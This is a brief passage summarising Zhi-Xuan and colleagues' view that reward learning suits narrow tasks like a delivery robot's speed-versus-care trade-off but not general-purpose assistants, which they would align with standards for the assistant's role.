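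Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other, as they probably are with a delivery robot's speed and care. They consider reward learning unsuitable for a general-purpose assistant, which they would align with standards for its role instead of a reward function inferred from one person's choices.
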